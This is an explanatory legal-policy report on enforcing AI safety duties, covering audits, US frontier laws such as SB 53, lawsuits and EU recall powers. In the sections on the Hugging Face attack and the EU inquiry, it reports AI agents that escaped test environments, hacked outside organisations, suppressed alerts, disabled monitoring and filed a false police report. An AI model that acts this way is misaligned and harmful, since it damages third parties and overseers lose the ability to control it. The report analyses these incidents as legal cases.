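A more pessimistic explanation for the shortage of penalties is that companies gradually redefine what the law requires. The sociologist Lauren Edelman traced this process in American employment law in *Working Law* (2016). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but was fairly unclear about what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with written policies, grievance procedures and training, which personnel managers and lawyers came to regard as compliance in themselves. Over the following decades judges increasingly did the same, treating the existence of a grievance procedure as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether it worked.

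The legal scholar Ari Waldman argued in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that the same thing was happening to data privacy. Companies answered vague legal duties with impact assessments, checklists and paper trails, which did little to change how engineers designed the products. If Edelman and Waldman are right, a victim or regulator who brings a case faces a company with extensive compliance documents and a judge who has learned to accept such documents.

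In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argued against relying on AI audits. It said nobody had settled which harms an audit should look for, so companies could steer audits towards the issues that threatened them least. It also argued that an audit requirement imposes a procedure without forbidding anything, so companies can treat it as a routine business expense, and that audits take attention away from firmer measures, such as bans on some practices. AI Now preferred investigations like the Australian competition regulator's inquiry into the algorithm of Trivago, a travel website. Officials in that inquiry examined whether the company had broken a specific rule, and used other evidence alongside the technical analysis.

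Much of this fits what happened under the DSA. When auditors assessed platforms' duty to reduce systemic risks, they mainly checked whether the platforms had documented their processes. AI Now's contrast between broad audits and narrow investigations also matches X's case well, since the Commission based its fine on specific rules and its own tests.

But the Commission rejected the favourable conclusion X presented from its auditor, whereas in the last step of Edelman's account the authorities accept the paperwork. This is only one case, and it involved a regulator, while Edelman studied judges. The conclusion was also fairly easy to reject because officials could try the search tool themselves. If an auditor had approved X's efforts to protect elections, the Commission would have had no simple way to check that conclusion.

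AI Now's claim that audits displace stronger rules has less support under the DSA, which requires audits and also prohibits specific practices. The Commission enforced the prohibitions first.

### Audits as evidence

The best reply to these critics is that audits create a record that later enforcement needs, even if the audit itself leads to nothing. The AI Now Institute concedes part of this, noting that the impact assessments companies write under European data protection law leave documents that regulators can use.

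In December 2026, for example, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission noted that the risk had appeared, largely unchanged, in Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can't easily claim that it didn't know about a risk it had reported itself.

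But those were Meta's own assessments, not independent audits. In the 2024 audits, the auditors of Facebook, Instagram and some other platforms gave no conclusion on systemic risk, which includes the duty at issue in this case. So the reply is right about documents in general, but the Commission had no audit conclusion on the duty where it would have been most useful.

New York's experience also gives the reply some support. The State Comptroller's staff found potential violations that the city's department had missed, and many of them were visible in the audits or in how employers had posted the audits.

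But companies have a reason to avoid audits if the findings may be used as evidence against them. Several people whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed said that company lawyers resisted audits for this reason. One internal auditor described companies that preferred not to examine their data because they would find a problem and then have to fix it. The more often regulators and courts rely on audits, the stronger this motive becomes, at least where audits are voluntary.

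A company that is legally required to have an audit can still hire an auditor who will examine it and then decline to give a conclusion, as X did. Lawmakers could discourage this by requiring auditors to report every test they ran and its result, even on duties where they withhold a conclusion. FTI's record of one failed test was more useful to the Commission than its verdict on the database.

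## What can US authorities do when a frontier developer breaches its safety commitments?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that let them fine a frontier developer for breaking its own safety promises. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect in 2027. California has since sued OpenAI over a serious incident, but it based the case mainly on two much older laws.

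### What California's SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, which it calls large frontier developers. Each large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten topics. These include how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use.

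The framework has to cover only catastrophic risks, which the law defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law would not cover a hiring tool that rejected every applicant over the age of 50.

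Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this results in death or injury
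- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This list is narrow. Suppose a model escapes from a test, breaks into a hospital's billing system and does $20 million of damage, but hurts nobody. The developer would probably have to report this only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth item describes. The public could not easily check whether the developer had complied, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries from January 2027.

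The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own safety framework, or if it makes a forbidden statement. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law doesn't require an outside audit, so the attorney general has to learn of a breach in some other way, possibly from the company's own safety staff. SB 53 protects these employees if they report a violation to the attorney general, and they can sue an employer that retaliates.

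### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final law lacks the audit requirement of earlier drafts.

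Illinois kept an audit requirement in the AI safety bill its governor signed on 6 July 2026. It became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
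| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Fine for not registering with the state | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

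Smaller differences in wording could matter in court. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic in its framework. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, which gives New York's attorney general a better argument against a vague framework. New York is also setting up an office within its financial regulator that can write further rules on reporting and publication, so the state can add requirements in these areas without a new law.

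The Illinois audit partly fixes the problem of findings that never leave the company. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies.

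The developer must publish the report and send it to the state within 30 days, but it may first redact both copies where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A finding that its security is poor might well qualify. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, and keep the full report for at least five years after it retires the model. An attorney general who suspects abuse would therefore at least know that there was a full report to request.

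A developer commits a violation if it skips the audit, but a bad audit report is not a violation in itself. The attorney general would have to prove that the developer broke one of the underlying duties, the most important of which is to follow a framework that the developer itself wrote.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An allegation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning it might aid serious cyberattacks.

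The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said that the framework required special safeguards to stop any model at that level from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

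OpenAI denied this and said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but it also said it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy and was relying on proxy tests.

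The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The exchange produced no ruling on whose reading was right.

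If the Midas Project is right about the wording, a prosecutor would need to show only that the safeguards were missing, because the model had a high rating. If OpenAI is right, the prosecutor would also have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI chose the tests for long-range autonomy, holds most of the data and admits that the tests are imperfect.

### Enforcing a standard that the company wrote

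SB 53 has no rule for interpreting a company's framework when its wording has two plausible meanings. In contract law, courts often read unclear words against the party that wrote them, which gives that party a reason to write clearly. California's legislators asked courts to interpret the act liberally but did not extend this to the companies' frameworks.

The law does favour the state by limiting its good-faith exception to misleading statements. The exception does not cover failures to comply, so on a plain reading, a developer that honestly misunderstood its own framework could still owe a penalty for breaking it, although a court might consider the violation less severe.

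Developers can also change their frameworks. If a change is material, SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but doesn't require the justification to be sound. A developer could drop a required test on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. For four weeks, anyone comparing the release with the published framework would think the developer had broken the law, even though it might have complied throughout.

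This gives companies an incentive to promise less. Each firm promise a developer adds to its framework gives the attorney general another way to sue it, but deleting promises is probably legal if the developer publishes its reasons on time. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law set a low floor, since it basically required companies to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it.

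There are still decent reasons to hold developers to safety commitments they write themselves. Legislators would struggle to write detailed tests for models that change every few months, and developers know their own systems best. SB 53 also turned voluntary promises into legal duties. Before 2026, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise.

Auditors in Illinois will eventually have to take a position on disputes like this one, because they can't say whether a developer "substantially complied" with an unclear promise without deciding what the promise means. The auditors of Europe's online platforms mostly avoided such judgements on systemic risk, and American auditors will have the same reasons to be cautious. A state could make their job easier by setting minimum content for frameworks, such as named tests, or by requiring developers to publish any reinterpretation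 before they release a model under it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. (Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.) According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It announced the incident on 21 July.

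*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an investigation after the attack. His office sent OpenAI subpoenas (legal demands for information). OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and replied mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

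On 16 November 2026 the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The state makes two main allegations. The first is that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, when it had left safeguards off its experimental models and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone who relies on a computer with an internet connection. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

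Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state also wants OpenAI to repay money that people and organisations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It is asking for a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

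OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. It also says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing similar behaviour. It disputes the charge of obstruction and says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

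The first of these arguments seems fairly weak as a defence to deception. If OpenAI told the public that its tests were under control when they weren't, it doesn't matter whether its competitors had the same trouble. The argument may help the state, because an attack is easier to foresee if the whole industry knows that agents sometimes escape. The argument is more relevant to the nuisance claim, where OpenAI can say that it took the same care as everyone else. The steps OpenAI has taken since July don't undo anything that happened before then, but they are a better answer to the request for a court order, since a judge may see less need to impose changes that OpenAI has already made.

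### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's title cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law. It does not cite SB 53. The penalty of $2,500 per violation that Smalley reports comes from the Unfair Competition Law.

SB 53 could still support a claim, because the Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful practices and so lets a prosecutor sue over a breach of another statute. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies include the published framework, the same facts could amount to a breach of SB 53. But the state has put the older laws first.

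They are easier to apply to these facts than SB 53. For a penalty under SB 53, the state would have to show that the experimental models were large enough to count as frontier models, that OpenAI's framework made a promise about this kind of testing, and that OpenAI broke it. The law's duty to report incidents may not help either. If the attack injured nobody and fell well short of a catastrophe, OpenAI had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes. Boone notes that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This comes closer to meeting that test, but the state would still have to prove deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk.

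In a deception case, by contrast, the state can rely on what OpenAI told the public. Ambiguous wording helps a company less here than in a dispute about its framework, because a reassuring statement can mislead ordinary people even if a lawyer can interpret it as true.

The older laws also let a judge order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, whereas the enforcement section of SB 53 provides only for financial penalties. The older laws' penalty per violation is much smaller, but the total would depend far more on how the court counted violations than on that amount. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, each defendant would owe $200,000 (80 × $2,500), a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted one for each person who saw a misleading statement, and a million people did, the total would be $2.5 billion.

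Unless the state brings SB 53 into the case through the Unfair Competition Law, a victory would not settle what it means to comply with a safety framework, and other developers would learn little about their duties under the statute. The nuisance claim would also leave a judge to decide how a company should test dangerous AI models, with no written standard to apply. OpenAI could argue that legislators considered this problem in 2025 and chose a lighter set of rules. The state would have a good reply, because SB 53 says that it does not limit remedies under existing law.

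### Lawsuits by private groups

On 29 September 2026, before the state sued, the legal nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the same attack (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The suit is not a class action on behalf of victims. OpenAI calls it "completely without merit".

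LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing someone to access it, without permission. OpenAI might reply that its agents did the hacking on their own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST cites another California law to block this defense. Since January 2026, that law has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

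This probably won't be enough by itself. The law removes one defence, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The state claims that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs, and the difference matters because a company that ignored them knew much more than one that missed them. The law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI may argue that LASST is the wrong plaintiff because the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's.

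New York's frontier law, by contrast, expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or "factor" was responsible for the harm.

In November four nonprofits filed a much broader suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs ask only for a court order, not damages. They cite press reports that several companies were investigating thousands of incidents in which AI models had acted without human control. In one incident, an AI agent allegedly gave a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the reports are accurate, they support OpenAI's point that it is not the only company with this problem.

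The nonprofits also rely on the companies' own warnings, quoting Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They argue that companies giving such warnings know they can't control their products and are building them anyway.

Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law generally have to show that they themselves lost money or property because of the practice. If they can, they may be able to base a claim on a violation of SB 53. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that SB 53 reserves penalties for the attorney general but, unlike the New York and Illinois laws, doesn't expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. California courts have sometimes let private plaintiffs base unfair competition claims on statutes that they couldn't enforce directly, but whether they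 would allow this for SB 53 is an open question.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, the same day that LASST sued OpenAI. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to a November client note from the law firm Arnold & Porter.) In December, six companies put the accord into practice by agreeing to hire outside auditors. According to Reuters, the six are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and they also agreed to form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

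The accord has no stated penalties. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, officials can criticise it in public or threaten to buy from its competitors, but they can't fine it for breaking the accord. It is also unclear what would count as a breach. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December for a small job it defined itself, and say it had met the deadline.

State law might eventually give such commitments more force. Illinois will let a developer comply with its act by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. A developer that chooses this route and fails to meet the federal standard violates Illinois law. If the federal government published audit standards as guidance and Illinois designated them, a developer that opted in could owe up to $1 million for a first breach. But the federal document must require independent audits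 at least as strict as those under the Illinois act, so a purely voluntary accord probably would not qualify.

Federal action can also weaken state law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

### Could a broken promise count as deception?

Even without a penalty in the accord, a company that breaks a public promise might violate consumer protection law. For decades, the Federal Trade Commission has used the federal ban on deceptive business practices against companies that broke their own privacy policies. States have similar bans. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, and its Attorney General is trying to hold Altman personally liable under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices and for public nuisance. That case concerns harm to people who use ChatGPT, including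 children, so it is closer to ordinary consumer protection than California's case, which concerns experiments inside a laboratory.

A company can break a promise without having deceived anyone. Suppose it announces in December that it will hire an auditor by the end of the month, then runs into trouble over the contract and hires nobody. If it meant what it said, it didn't lie. The authorities would have a better case if they found emails showing that it never intended to hire anyone, or if the company's website still claimed in March that an independent auditor checked its controls. Statements about what a company is doing now are generally easier to prove false than statements about what it will do. This helps California, because the assurances it is challenging concerned how OpenAI was already running its tests.

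The authorities would normally also have to show that the statement mattered to the people who heard it. Few people choose a chatbot because of how the developer isolates its experiments. A hospital or bank buying an AI system might care a great deal, so promises made to business customers may be a better basis for a case.

SB 53 avoids some of these difficulties because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies whether or not any customer relied on them. But it makes an exception for good faith. OpenAI's February statement that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 would therefore be lawful if it was sincere and reasonable, even if a court later decided that the Midas Project had read the framework correctly.

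Deception law also gives companies a reason to say less, since a specific promise is easier to prove false than a vague one. Warnings carry legal risk too, now that the nonprofits are quoting executives' predictions against their companies. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to avoid publishing either specific promises or warnings. SB 53 limits how far a large developer can follow that advice by requiring it to publish a framework and, with each new model, a summary of its risk assessments.

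## How can regulators stop or correct an AI system already in use?

California's SB 53 provides for fines but not for orders to change a model already in use. Under the European Union's AI Act, officials can order a company to repair an AI system, stop selling it or recall it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models built on unlawfully used data. The European powers are far broader, but many won't apply to high-risk systems such as hiring tools until December 2027 or later.

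### From self-assessment to recall

The AI Act places heavy duties on developers of "high-risk" systems. These systems include software for sensitive decisions, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety-related AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The Act applies to anyone who puts a system on the EU market, wherever they are based (text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

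If the American developer of the supermarket chain's hiring tool wants to sell it in France once the high-risk rules apply, the developer can do its own assessment of the tool, without a notified body. Even developers of biometric systems can often do this if they follow the EU's technical standards. AI in a medical device goes through the existing procedure for that device, which often involves a notified body.

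After the sale, the developer has to monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules in each member state. The usual deadline is 15 days after the developer learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. A breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights can count as a serious incident, so illegal age discrimination would qualify. But if nobody has compared the results of older and younger applicants, the developer won't know there is an incident to report.

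The authority can also act on a complaint or on its own suspicions. If it finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act, it must require corrective action, which may include withdrawal or recall, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 79*. Withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall also requires the developer to take back or disable the copies customers already have.

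The developer must correct every affected copy in the EU, not only those in the country that found the problem. If the developer fails to act in time, that country's authority can restrict, withdraw or recall the system, and must notify the Commission and the other member states, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. Other countries then normally have three months to object. If none does, they must all restrict the system too, so action by one country's authority can lead to a product's removal from the whole EU market. If a country or the Commission objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified.

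An authority decides whether to impose a fine separately from whether to stop or correct a system. It can recall a system without fining anyone, or fine a company that has already fixed the problem.

### When a system passes its assessment and is still dangerous

In one scenario, the hiring tool began to mark down older applicants only after a jobs site introduced a new résumé template. The developer's assessment was honest and correct at the time, and the tool may still meet every requirement of the Act.

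Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, if an authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the EU AI Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the company to remove the risk. The authority first consults the national body responsible for the rights concerned, such as an equality commission. The developer can't cite its compliance assessment as a defence, because the authority has already accepted that the system complies.

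The authority could therefore order the developer to retrain the tool without proving that anyone was at fault. It could fine the developer only for ignoring the order, since that would be a breach. The order would not help applicants the tool had already rejected, who would have to seek compensation under another law.

The power to stop or correct an AI system already in use is valuable because assessments will inevitably miss some risks. But regulators have to discover the risk first, and a self-assessed hiring tool may reach thousands of applicants before any official looks at it.

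### Later dates and an exemption for older systems

In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
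| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being in place on time.

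High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. If the developer sells one copy of its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without the assessment. Read literally, the exemption covers everything in the Act except the bans, so a national authority might be unable to use the Act to recall the tool. Laws on discrimination and data protection would still apply.

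The exemption gives a developer a reason to launch before the deadline and then leave the design alone, even if a redesign would make the tool fairer. AI products change so often that many will lose the exemption quickly. But it isn't clear how much retraining amounts to a significant change in design, and developers will have an interest in calling their changes minor.

### What companies can be fined

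The Act sets maximum fines in three tiers.

| Breach | Fixed maximum | Maximum share of worldwide annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned kind of AI | €35 million | 7% |
| Breaking most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | €15 million | 3% |
| Giving authorities or notified bodies false or misleading information | €7.5 million | 1% |

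Fines are capped at the higher of the two figures for a large company and generally at the lower for a small or medium-sized one. The 2026 amendments extended the lower cap to "small mid-caps", except for fines over banned AI. These companies have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that sells a high-risk system without assessing it can now be fined at most €3 million, down from €15 million.

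### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, polices general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, instead of national authorities. Since August 2025, developers have had to document these models and respect copyright. Developers of the most capable models, which the EU's AI Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce severe risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

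On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, and fine the developer up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk revealed by an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are "requests" under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

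The 2026 amendments also put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Parliament and Council gave the office more powers over these systems. Its staff can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question employees. The office can also order a company to keep data that it might otherwise delete, such as a log that a server overwrites every week.

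The office can also make a company's promises legally binding. Suppose a chatbot developer under investigation offers to retrain its model by June, and the office accepts the offer in a formal decision. If the developer misses the deadline, the office can fine it for breaking the commitment, without first proving the original suspected breach. American authorities have no comparable way to enforce the White House accord.

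Daily penalties may be more effective than fines at getting a system changed. A company might treat a single fine as a cost of doing business, but daily penalties add up until it complies. The AI Office can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that it disobeys an order. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, could therefore owe €5 million a day. The maximum fine for an ordinary breach is 3% of annual turnover, which would be €1.095 billion for this company. Its daily penalties could exceed that after 219 days.

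Before the AI Office decides a case, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let the company see the case file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission took almost two years to fine X under a similar procedure. Investigations under the AI Act may well take as long, since the office has to prove what a model can do as well as what a company did.

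### Too few officials and a difficult first case

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The amendments entitle the AI Office to "adequate resources" but leave the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

National authorities are further behind. Each member state had to name a single point of contact for market surveillance by August 2025. Only eight of the 27 had told the Commission of theirs by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The delay to the high-risk rules gives the others time to catch up, but each country also needs staff who can tell whether a hiring tool is biased, which is harder than naming an office.

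The AI Office sent its first information requests to model developers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Mätzler's company represents model developers in dealings with the office, and describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. In New York, complaints failed partly because applicants couldn't see the software. A developer's staff and business customers are much better placed to notice a breach.

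Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the European Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU.

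By 6 December the Commission had taken no action beyond these requests and was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

The main legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument has some merit, because a research exemption is much easier to justify when an experiment stays in the laboratory than when it breaks into another company's computers. But a court may apply the exemption as written. The attack on Hugging Face also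 came weeks before the Commission could fine anyone, though developers' duties had applied for almost a year.

Even if the Commission wins that argument, withdrawal and recall would not have stopped these agents. OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models that customers couldn't buy, so there was nothing to take off the market. The Commission would have had to know about the company's tests and change how it ran them. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

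### When the FTC made companies delete models

The FTC has no AI law to enforce. It relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and has used Section 5 and a children's privacy law to make companies delete models. It orders this because a company that trains a model on photos it had no right to use, then deletes only the photos, keeps most of what it gained.

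Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company told users it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but turned it on by default for most of them and gave them no way to turn it off. The company also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept the photos. According to Millar and Marshall, Everalbum allegedly combined users' photos with millions of public images to develop face recognition services, which it sold to businesses.

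The FTC's case against Everalbum was based on deception. The settlement, which the FTC made final in 2021, required Everalbum to delete the photos of users who had left, the facial data it had derived without consent, and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed from users' photos without their explicit consent. Everalbum paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't seek one for a first violation of Section 5. A class action over the same photos, under an Illinois law on biometric data, had been settled in February 2021, according to Weil's *FTC orders destruction of algorithms created from unlawfully acquired data*.

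The deletion may have had little effect on Everalbum. The company, by then called Paravision, said in January 2021 that it had already released a newer face recognition model trained without Ever users' photos.

In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC relied on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data online from a child under 13. The companies had to delete the data they had collected illegally, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. The Act provides for civil penalties, so in this case the FTC could demand money as well as deletion.

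In 2023, the FTC brought a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the complaint, staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers because of false matches. In less than a week, the software reported matches for one person over 900 times, in more than 130 stores. The FTC called this an unfair practice, which roughly means that it caused substantial harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by its benefits. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had broken a 2010 data security order.

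In a settlement with the FTC, Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance in its stores for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms developed from them, and to tell outside companies holding any of this material to delete it too. The settlement applied to Rite Aid as the deployer, but the suppliers of the face recognition software were not part of the case and could keep selling it to other shops.

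All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could have forced them to delete a model. The Everalbum and WW settlements would also help little against a harmful model trained on lawfully obtained data. If applicants had freely provided their résumés to train the supermarket chain's tool, the FTC would need an argument based on harm to the applicants, closer to the one it used against Rite Aid.

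### The FTC's change of approach

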